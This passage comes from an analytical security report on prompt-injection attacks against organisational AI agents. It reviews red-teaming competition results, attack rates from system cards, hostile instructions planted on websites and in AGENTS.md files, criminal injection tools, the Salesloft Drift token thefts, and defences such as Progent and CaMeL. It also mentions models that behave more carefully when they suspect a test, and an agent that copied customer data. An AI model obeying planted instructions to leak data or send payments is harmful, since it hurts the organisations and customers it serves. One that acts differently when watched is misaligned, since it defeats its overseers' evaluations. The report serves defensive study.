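*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier baseline, a contest on Gray Swan's website from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Its sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute and several developers whose models were targets, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes.

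The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, rules it had to follow and simulated tools. In one, the participant tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Participants could talk to the agent or plant text in material it would read, and they didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges scored the results, with human experts available for appeals.

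More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to break its rules in every kind of task they tried. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect attacks 36.8%. This suggests a greater risk for agents that read mail from strangers, although the two kinds of attack may not have been tried on equally difficult tasks.

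The study calculates these percentages per user session, and a session could presumably contain several attempts. Its overall rate is 12.7%, whereas dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%. The overall rate also includes scenarios about producing forbidden content, such as scams, which have little to do with stealing an organisation's data.

The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most models broke them in nearly all scenarios with ten. Every attack in the collection had already worked on some model, so these rates approximate the success of an attacker with a good stock of tested attacks. They are a poor estimate for someone writing a first injection, and developers have since released much more resistant models.

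### The 2026 competition

Dziemian and colleagues' competition, also held on Gray Swan's website, more closely resembled attacks on an organisational agent because it covered only indirect injection. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker has to plant text in a marketing email to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

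After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). They succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that called tools in areas such as finance, healthcare and online shopping, compared with 3.13% against agents operating a computer screen and 2.51% against coding agents. The insurer's agent is most like the tool-calling agents.

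Even at a success rate of 0.5%, a persistent attacker could still succeed. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

Attackers could also reuse attacks across models. 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with minor changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. An attacker could therefore prepare an injection against a model that anyone can rent, then send it to a company's agent without knowing which model that agent uses.

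The 2025 rates are per session and the 2026 rates are per attempt, so the drop between the two competitions does not show that attacks became far less successful. The later contest also used different tasks and required concealment in most scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that have one turn to succeed, since real attackers know less about the conversation. That is reasonable for the average participant, but a skilled attacker with the same information would presumably do better. The rates include every failed practice attempt by beginners, and a few skilled people found a disproportionate share of the successful attacks. The researchers also switched off most models' "thinking", an optional stage in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Their limited evidence suggests that thinking can help, since one model resisted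 reused attacks slightly better with it on.

Both Gray Swan and the developers had an interest in the results. Gray Swan develops tools for testing AI systems by attacking them, and several of the study's authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, whose models were tested. Other authors came from British and American government institutes. Hiding the models' names from participants made it harder for anyone to favour a sponsor.

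### What the newest system cards report

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on how it tested the model, contains two measurements of indirect injection. In OpenAI's own automated test, 0.21% of attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% for Sol.

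Attack success fell about eighteenfold in OpenAI's test but only about threefold in Gray Swan's. OpenAI both trains and tests its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, so Astra may have become especially good at resisting that attacker's style. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that hadn't contributed to the training data, but it doesn't mention doing this for injection. Gray Swan's result is probably the better indication of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks, although someone who studied Astra specifically might find better attacks than those in a fixed collection.

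Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are lower. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan benchmark success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The same passage reports 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's card reports 27.0% for that model. The attacks or the settings must have differed, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% don't show which model is safer.

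Even closely related models can rank differently from one test to another. The passage that Schneier on Security quotes describes the other GPT-5.6 models as less robust than Sol. But Sol was the weakest of the three in OpenAI's own tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. A company choosing the most robust of the three would pick a different model depending on which developer's report it read.

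The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, with Anthropic's safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If attacks succeeded in 2% of such scenarios, a set of 129 would still contain no successes about 7% of the time. Anthropic also chose the scenarios, which ran in its own software.

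Attack success depends heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, withstood 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks often succeeded when it operated a graphical interface, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's February 2026 system card. The rates below come from different tests, so they don't form a ranking.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success | Reported by |
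|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 1 | Not specified | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's attacks on coding, computer-use and tool-using agents | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Not specified | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not specified | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
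| Claude Opus 5, browser agent in 129 scenarios | Not specified | On | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser agent | 1 | Off | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser agent | 1 | On | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
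| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0% | VentureBeat |

Anthropic's later models seem to have kept improving. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances, and that it refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison. A model that resists planted text may therefore still comply with a dishonest user. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 has improved too, which matters because companies often run routine agents on cheaper models.

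Test results for Anthropic's more recent Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also less certain. Their output mentioned that they might be being tested more often than any other recent Claude model's did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model acts more carefully whenever something looks like a test, its scores will make it look safer than it is.

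### From a model's score to a company's agent

The insurer can't assume the newest model's rate applies to its support agent, because its platform may run an older model. When Pluto Security tested Copilot Studio, the default planner was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attacks on that model succeeded in 50.7% of attempts in Anthropic's browser tests with safeguards off, according to VentureBeat. That isn't Copilot Studio's rate either, because planning there is a different job from browsing and Microsoft adds its own safeguards. The insurer would have to attack a copy of its own agent, with the same tools and settings, to find the actual rate.

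Even that rate wouldn't show how much an attacker gains from each success, which depends on what the agent's tools can return or change.

### Did only 11% of agents survive?

Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported in its June headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document", which seemed to give a rate for commercial products. The figure comes from the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), Adversa AI's review of 100 agents for the second quarter of 2026.

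The 11% is the share of agents that Adversa AI placed in "Fortified Leaders", one of four groups based on its scores. According to Adversa's page on Copilot Studio, the scores reflect each agent's "documented default configuration" and draw on known vulnerabilities, other people's research and vendors' documents. The page describes no attacks by Adversa itself, so the 11% isn't a measured attack result.

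Adversa says this group has partial defences that researchers have bypassed, whereas Tech Times describes it as agents with many ways in for an attacker but strong defences to match. The group includes Copilot Studio, which scored 8 out of 15 for defences. Adversa cites ShareLeak and the theft of customer records through an agent's inbox as evidence against the platform, so at least one of the supposed survivors had already failed against hostile text.

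Not all of the other 89% failed. An agent with few ways in for attackers belongs in a different group regardless of how good its defences are, and it could be safer than Copilot Studio.

The scoring method also penalises products that researchers have studied closely. Adversa starts from an agent's documented features and raises the risk score if someone has demonstrated an attack, so a platform that nobody has tested would avoid the increase without being any safer. Copilot Studio scored 5 this way, although the scale nominally ends at 4. The evidence for its score includes flaws from 2024 that Microsoft has since repaired.

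Adversa is a security vendor and benefits when companies worry about their agents, though Tech Times calls its review independent. Its recommendations include connecting Copilot Studio to an outside security provider. The review can help an administrator find risky defaults, such as web chat without a login, but it has no data on how often attacks succeed.

### What one demonstration can establish

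The tests on Copilot Studio, Agentforce and ServiceNow in earlier sections were proofs of concept. Zenity showed with four emails that a stranger could get customer records out of an agent built like its replica. One success proves that a route exists and gives the vendor something to fix. It can also disprove a claim that a safeguard makes the theft impossible.

A demonstration doesn't show how often an attack succeeds unless the researchers also report how many attempts failed. They normally publish the version that worked, on an agent they built or chose themselves, so a reader can't tell whether the attack took one attempt or fifty.

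It also can't show how many companies have a similar agent. To estimate that, someone would need to examine a representative sample of real agents, including their tools, permissions and login settings.

Even a good success rate applies only to hostile inputs and doesn't measure how often attacks occur. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a low rate still matters when an agent processes thousands of outside inputs a day, and they are right that volume gives attackers more opportunities. But the number of thefts also depends on how many of those inputs are hostile. If the insurer receives 5,000 emails a day and the success rate is 1%, it loses no data to injections when none of the emails contains one, but it may lose data on a day when one attacker sends 100 emails that do.

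## Have attackers done this to real organisations?

Two searches of news coverage up to December 2026 found no confirmed case of an attacker stealing a company's data by misleading its agent on an agent-building platform. But criminals have used credentials from an AI chat product to steal data from many companies, and people have planted instructions for agents on public websites.

Public reports about attacks on agents describe very different events, which fall into four classes:

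- **Confirmed theft through an agent.** An attacker made a real organisation's agent hand over data, and the victim or an investigator confirmed it.
- **Theft with an agent product's credentials.** An attacker took the credentials that an agent product held and used them directly, without misleading a model.
- **Hostile instructions in circulation.** Someone planted or sold text meant to misdirect agents, but nobody has confirmed that it caused harm.
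- **Research demonstrations.** Researchers attacked an agent in a test environment. Nearly all the attacks in earlier sections, from Zenity's four emails to SalesBleed, belong here.

### The search for a confirmed theft

A search of news from June to December 2026 for attacks on Copilot Studio, Agentforce or ServiceNow agents returned only demonstrations and attacks in which the intruder used their own AI agent. A second search, for breaches through a company's own agent between September and December, returned mainly the case in The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*. In that case, an outsider allegedly used an agent to break into an organisation's system, change personal data and view invoices.

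Neither search covered the whole web. They could have missed a theft that only a small outlet or a specialist report mentioned, and they would have missed most coverage from before June 2026.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used agents as tools, and Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes laboratory agents that broke into systems during tests. Both kinds of incident are a different problem because nobody turned the victim's own agent against it.

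The case closest to a confirmed theft involves a coding agent, a tool that writes and runs code on a developer's computer. The evidence is second-hand. fixvibecode's *The Agent Did What You Told It Not To* reports that the security firm Field Effect caught the attack on April 23. A developer had copied a software project that looked legitimate. The project's configuration led the agent to download and run a program that steals passwords, and credentials left the machine within two minutes.

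If that account is right, an attacker robbed a real victim through an agent. The agent treated a stranger's project file as instructions, and it could run a downloaded program without anyone stopping it. But this agent worked on a developer's own machine. The insurer's support agent can only query records and send mail, so the same trick couldn't make it run a program.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

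The best-documented theft connected with an agent product needed no prompt injection. Drift is an AI chat product from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used Drift to let website visitors contact it and, like many other customers, had connected Drift to its Salesforce system (Cloudflare, 2025). Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

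The intruder started with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies store source code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that Mandiant, the Google incident-response firm Salesloft had hired, found that the intruder downloaded material from the account, added a guest user and set up automated workflows between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's part of Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* notes that Salesloft did not say how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

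A token normally works for anyone who has it. The intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce systems from August 8 until at least August 18, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google and Mandiant (2025). The intruder looked up customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google concluded that the intruder mainly wanted to collect credentials for further break-ins.

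Cloudflare, one of the victims, reported that the intruder logged in to its Salesforce system on August 12 and spent the next two days finding out what it held, how many records there were and how much data the system would release at a time. On August 16 the intruder returned to count the support cases. The next day, the intruder used a different server to copy the text of those cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

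The stolen text did not include attachments, but customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests. This put Cloudflare's customers at risk even if they had never used Drift. In the stolen text, Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens, which customers' programs use to control their Cloudflare services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use.

The security failure was in Drift's token storage. Salesforce received requests with valid tokens, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. At Cloudflare, though, the intruder used the tokens from rented servers. A rule that accepted them only from Drift's network addresses would have blocked those logins.

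On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft had indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Google corrected this on August 28, after finding that on August 9 the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google cancelled those tokens too, and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

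Cancelling the tokens stopped the intruder from taking more data but did not cancel the credentials in the data already stolen, which customers had to find and replace themselves. Cloudflare also disconnected all outside products from its Salesforce system, then reconnected them with new credentials that it now replaces every week.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign* gives the figure without the word "potentially". The victims included Palo Alto Networks, whose Unit 42 researchers tested several of the platforms discussed in earlier sections.

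The thefts are poor evidence that attackers can mislead agents, because no model made any of the decisions. The intruder would have gained the same access by stealing the same tokens from a calendar application. The thefts still matter for organisational agents because agent-building platforms also store credentials for many customers' systems, and an attacker who got into such a store could use those credentials without writing a prompt injection.

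### Hostile text on public websites

In April 2026, Google and the security firm Forcepoint each reported finding indirect injections on real websites. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google searched an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, mostly blogs, forums and comment sections. Some of the injections were harmless, such as pranks that would change an agent's tone. Others were meant to manipulate search results, steal keys or delete files.

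Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Help Net Security doesn't say how many pages that percentage is based on, so the increase may involve very few pages.

Forcepoint's ten examples, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, are just as mixed. One tells agents to credit a particular consultant and recommend his services. Another tries to make a coding agent delete files, and a third gives a payment agent complete directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint concluded from the exact amount and steps that the author meant to use the payment text immediately. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show that any agent sent the money.

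Forcepoint found these pages partly by searching for phrases typical of crude injections, so it would have missed subtler ones. It noticed the same templates on several sites, which suggests people were sharing tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. In July, the security firm Zscaler found more sites with hidden text, this time meant to make agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

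Most of this text could harm only an agent that reads web pages and can also make payments, run commands or access secret keys. The insurer's support agent never opens web pages, so an attacker would have to send similar text to its mailbox.

### Injection tools for sale

In its threat report *Notes from Underground*, Proofpoint says it found tools for indirect prompt injection on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. The report's claims are more cautious than the title of Underhill's coverage of it, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which suggests that criminals have already changed their methods.

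The email tool writes its instructions in the same colour as the background, so a person sees an ordinary message but an agent also processes the hidden text. The calendar tool may be more useful to an attacker, because an invitation can appear in someone's calendar before they accept it. An agent that summarises the day's meetings would then process the hidden text even if its user hadn't opened anything. Sellers also plan to put instructions into online advertisements, which would place them on websites the attacker doesn't control.

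Proofpoint calls these methods experimental and reports no victims. It also doubts whether agents would process the instructions in one of the sample PDFs, because of where the tool put them. Its findings show that some criminals expect to sell such tools, but not that the tools work.

Proofpoint says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from researchers, and that criminals have turned to AI systems less than many security managers expected. It thinks criminals have little reason to change while tricking people still works so well. Proofpoint sells email security and would gain if companies feared these systems, which makes its restrained assessment more convincing.

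The security firm Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and the Model Context Protocol rose by 67%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). The figure combines all three subjects, and criminals who mention agents may only want to use them as tools, so it doesn't measure how much interest in injection has grown.

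### Files that target coding agents

In October 2026, the security firm Forever Security found a hostile instruction file called AGENTS.md on a customer's computer. Developers usually use this name for files that give coding agents instructions about a project. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file looked like ordinary engineering notes but told the agent to install a malicious software package and send out session tokens, which prove that a user has logged in.

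The file was in the Downloads folder. Forever Security doesn't know how it got there, but suspects that a compromised website made the browser save it, which some browsers allow without a click. For the attack to work, a developer would then have had to start a coding agent in that folder. The researchers reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

Forever Security says it stopped the real attack before it did meaningful damage. TechRadar's headline suggests the customer's agent ran the malware, but its article is unclear about how far the agent got. These reports show that a hostile instruction was in circulation, but they don't confirm that anything was stolen.

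The agents trusted a file because of its name, even though a website may have put it there. Forever Security says the developers of Codex and Claude Code have nothing to patch, because the agents are supposed to follow such files. It advises users to read instruction files they did not write, to leave approval steps and sandboxes on, and not to start agents in the Downloads folder. Anyone who finds a planted instruction file should assume that their tokens have leaked and replace them.

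Google has linked a different malicious file for coding tools to an attacker it already tracks. The file came with what looked like a coding exercise and took effect when a developer opened the project's folder. The developer's code editor appears to have processed the file as configuration, so the attack may not have involved an injection.

Malicious add-ons for agents are also becoming more common. The antivirus company ESET examined 900,000 agent skills in public collections. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*. That is only about 0.3% of those examined, and the article doesn't report how many people installed one. Bitsight's researchers followed forum discussion of a campaign called FakeGit, which used about 7,600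 fraudulent GitHub projects to spread malware. More than 800 of them posed as agent skills or MCP servers. An employee could expose an organisation to these attacks by carelessly downloading an add-on, even if no agent had misread anything.

### How a test became an incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions*, refers to the study in which Unit 42 deployed its own agent and used the default service agent's token. The entry's summary correctly mentions security researchers, but its explanation presents the exploitation as real and as having led directly to harm, so the database counts the study as an incident.

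The OECD states on the page that AI wrote both the summary and the explanation, and that the information doesn't represent its official views. The same database lists BeyondTrust's test of the AgentCore sandbox as a hazard. That test was also a proof of concept by a security company, and only the hazard label is right.

Anyone counting the database's incidents to measure how often criminals attack agents would include Unit 42's test, and might include the Drift thefts because news reports call Drift an AI chat agent. Neither case involved a criminal misleading a victim's agent.

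### Why there may be thefts that nobody has reported

A lack of reports is not very reassuring, because companies often don't notice such thefts. The Drift intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system from unfamiliar servers and exported the company's support cases in a single job. Although Cloudflare sells security services, it began responding only when Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on August 23, six days after the export.

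An injected agent would be harder to notice, because its lookups and emails resemble its routine work. The log may also leave out the text that caused a suspicious lookup. AgentCore's optional logs, for example, hide the text of new memory entries. An investigator who can't see the email or web page that the agent read can't easily tell a theft from a mistake by the model. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* reports that monitoring at the software company WorkOS did not flag a researcher's runaway agent copying customer data, and that the researcher came forward. The victim's own agent wasn't involved there either, but the case shows that a company can miss a large extraction.

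Companies that do notice a theft may say little about it. When Salesloft warned customers on August 20, it asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but gave no sign that anyone had stolen tokens, Krebs on Security (2025) reported. The intruder had taken Cloudflare's data three days earlier. By September, only 22 companies had confirmed that the thefts affected them, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). Google's count of 700 may include some that lost nothing, so silence may not explain the whole difference. When platforms say they know of no exploitation, they are relying on the same imperfect detection and reporting.

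The lack of reports is still some evidence, though weak, that such thefts are uncommon. Criminals who steal data often sell it or demand a ransom, so if there had been many thefts, some would probably have come to light. But a few careful ones could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Employees who see too much

Companies can also suffer harm without an attacker. Zenity's Michael Bargury said agents had revealed information to the wrong employees in many cases, but he gave no number and named no company. He attributes this to permission systems that rely on people giving up if a file is hard enough to find. "But agents don't get frustrated or tired," he said, as quoted by People Matters.

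Suppose someone at the insurer shared a folder of restructuring plans with the whole company five years ago and forgot about it. Without an agent, a clerk would have had to know where to look to find the plans. If she asks an agent to help write her goals for next year, it may find the plan to close her department and mention it in the answer. Nobody has planted any text, and the agent has stayed within her permissions, which were too broad from the start.

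The example in People Matters is very similar, and readers could mistake it for a real incident. In a TikTok sketch, an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns that her job could end in February. The sketch is fictional, but the article opens by warning that Copilot could expose planned layoffs.

Microsoft has acknowledged one real fault, which it says it has fixed. In response to an ordinary request, Copilot could summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even when a company's data protection policy should have prevented it. These were the users' own folders, so the fault isn't evidence that anyone read a colleague's mail.

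## Which defences work, and what do they leave open?

In tests, defences that limit what an agent can do have held up better than those that try to recognise hostile text. Each defence removes one of the conditions an attacker needs: hostile text in the prompt, access to something valuable, a way to send it out, or a harmful action the agent can take. Most of these defences also make the agent less useful.

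### Keeping hostile text out

An agent that serves only employees can refuse mail from outside the company. The insurer can't do this with its support mailbox, but it could move routine questions to a web page where customers log in, enter a claim number and choose a question from a list. The page would have no free-text box where an attacker could write an instruction.

When an agent has to read untrusted text, companies rely on models trained to resist injection and on classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against injection and jailbreaking. The published attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero, but success rose above 90% for most of them when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence.

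Some of these tests used AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that emphasise the user's request in the prompt, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded over 95% of the time. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against a specially trained model from 2% to 96%. Three of the four classifiers, including Google's Model Armor, let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

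Several of the researchers work for Google DeepMind, so they had little to gain from breaking a Google product. They also gave themselves advantages that a real attacker may lack. For example, their automated attack on the classifiers received a confidence score after each attempt, while a stranger who emails the insurer sees at most a reply.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tried a weaker attacker who learned only whether each injection had worked and got six rounds of improvement. These are some of their results with GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model:

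| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack success | Adapted attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| CaMeL | Separates the plan from outside data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

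Adapting the attack made it more successful against all three filters but not against Progent or CaMeL. The two classifiers also blocked so much harmless text that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

Against this attacker, switching to Claude Haiku 4.5 would have stopped more attacks than adding any of the filters to the weaker model. Adapted attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded less than 2% of the time, with or without a defence.

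A stronger attacker reduces that advantage. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested models against 16 AI agents that worked together to attack them in each of 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios but all 320 in only 66. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each held out in one scenario. When weaker models ran the attack, Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in at least 96% of scenarios.

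The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had switched off the safeguards that Google puts around its models. In a smaller test with those safeguards on, their method still succeeded against an older Gemini model in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The goals in the main test were mostly harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's request, so the results don't measure theft. They still matter to the insurer, because looking up another customer's claim also looks like a harmless tool call.

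Classifiers are still worth turning on. Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers stop some unsophisticated attacks, and much of the hostile text that Google and Forcepoint found on public websites was crude. But a company should expect a persistent attacker to get past its classifiers.

The risk also depends on how narrowly the agent's task is defined. In Ma and colleagues' tests of PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 54.2% when the user let outside text determine the action. An agent that handles "whatever customers ask for" resembles the second case. The insurer would reduce the risk by giving its agent a short list of permitted tasks.

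### Reducing what the agent can reach

Narrow tools work even when the model follows the attacker, because a claims lookup tied to the customer's login can't return somebody else's claim.

Progent applies the same idea to each task by checking every tool call against a policy on permitted tools and inputs. In Ma and colleagues' main results, adapted attacks got past it 0.5% to 7.7% of the time across five models, and it lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by at most about 11 percentage points. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent's developers found a similar range, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, when they attacked their own system.

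Progent did much worse on a second, more open-ended set of tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 6.7% of the harmless tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence. 12.7% of adapted attacks still succeeded. Progent uses a language model to write its policies, so a mistake by that model can weaken the protection. The insurer's maker already knows which tools a claims enquiry needs and could instead write the policy once by hand.

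The agent's identity sets a second limit on access in case a tool is broader than its maker thought. The agent can use the user's own credentials or, if it runs unattended, a narrow account. Connector policies stop makers from widening this access by connecting the agent to other systems. None of these settings prevents an attacker from misusing access that the agent needs for its job.

### Closing the exits

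A destination allowlist should cover every tool that can send something, including email, which Salesforce's Trusted URLs left open to PipeLeak.

A chat window that displays only plain text doesn't load images, so attackers can't use them to send data out, as they did in GeminiJack, ForcedLeak and EchoLeak. Employees lose images and formatted links, which matters little for an agent that looks up claims. Companies also have to turn off link previews in the chat programs where the agent posts.

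For agents that run code, a private network blocks ordinary connections, but the customer also has to filter domain-name lookups, as the tests on AgentCore's code interpreter showed.

These controls do nothing if the attacker is the person the agent is answering. Tenable's researchers, for example, received other customers' card details in their chat with the AI travel agent. Protecting a customer-facing agent therefore depends more on limiting what its tools can do than on blocking the routes by which it could send data elsewhere.

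### Asking a person, and watching the agent

Human confirmation can stop an injected action, but only if the person approving it reads what the agent is about to do and isn't the attacker. In BodySnatcher, Costello impersonated an administrator and approved his own request.

People also start to approve prompts by reflex when software asks them too often. Tallam and Miller (2025) warn of this in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, citing earlier research on security fatigue. They don't measure it for agents, so it is unclear how many harmful actions an employee would approve. The workload alone rules out having a person approve every action. If the insurer's agent answers 5,000 emails a day, checking each reply for ten seconds would take a clerk almost 14 hours.

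Tallam and Miller suggest letting agents read ordinary data without approval, asking for a quick confirmation before changes inside the user's own workspace, and requiring stronger approval for payments and outgoing mail. Under this scheme, every reply the insurer's agent sends would still need the stronger approval. The insurer could instead require approval only for messages to new addresses and changes to bank details. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and data, taken directly from the tool call, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary.

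Runtime monitoring checks an agent's actions against rules as the agent works, but false alarms are a problem. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied general rules to recorded AgentDojo runs. A set of five rules flagged 10 of 46 harmless office runs, and one rule alone flagged 11 of 25 harmless banking runs. At the office rate, the insurer would get about 1,100 false alarms a day.

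Rules written for one agent can raise far fewer false alarms. An agent that answers one customer about one claim never needs two customers' records in the same run, so the insurer could block any run that requests a second. The software has to stop the action as well as flag it, and Microsoft's safeguards failed to stop it in ShareLeak.

### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the data

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025, building on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. One language model plans and a second reads untrusted text, so the text can't change the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

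Suppose a clerk at the insurer asks the agent to send the status of claim 4817 to the address in the customer's latest email:

1. The planning model receives only the clerk's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address, fetches the claim and sends the status to that address.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with where it came from and who may read it.
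3. The second model reads the email. It has no tools and returns only the value that the program asked for, in this case an address. The interpreter keeps the email's label on that value.
4. The interpreter fetches the claim and labels it as readable only by the claims staff and that customer.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a small piece of code that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels. The insurer's policy allows claim data to go only to people who may read it. If the extracted address doesn't belong to one of them, the interpreter refuses.

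If the email contains an injected instruction to fetch other claims, the agent does not fetch them, because the program has no such step and the planning model never processes the email. The injection can still make the second model return the attacker's address, but the policy blocks the message. The policy would also block a message to a genuine customer who had just changed her address, which shows why CaMeL completes fewer tasks.

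### How well CaMeL works

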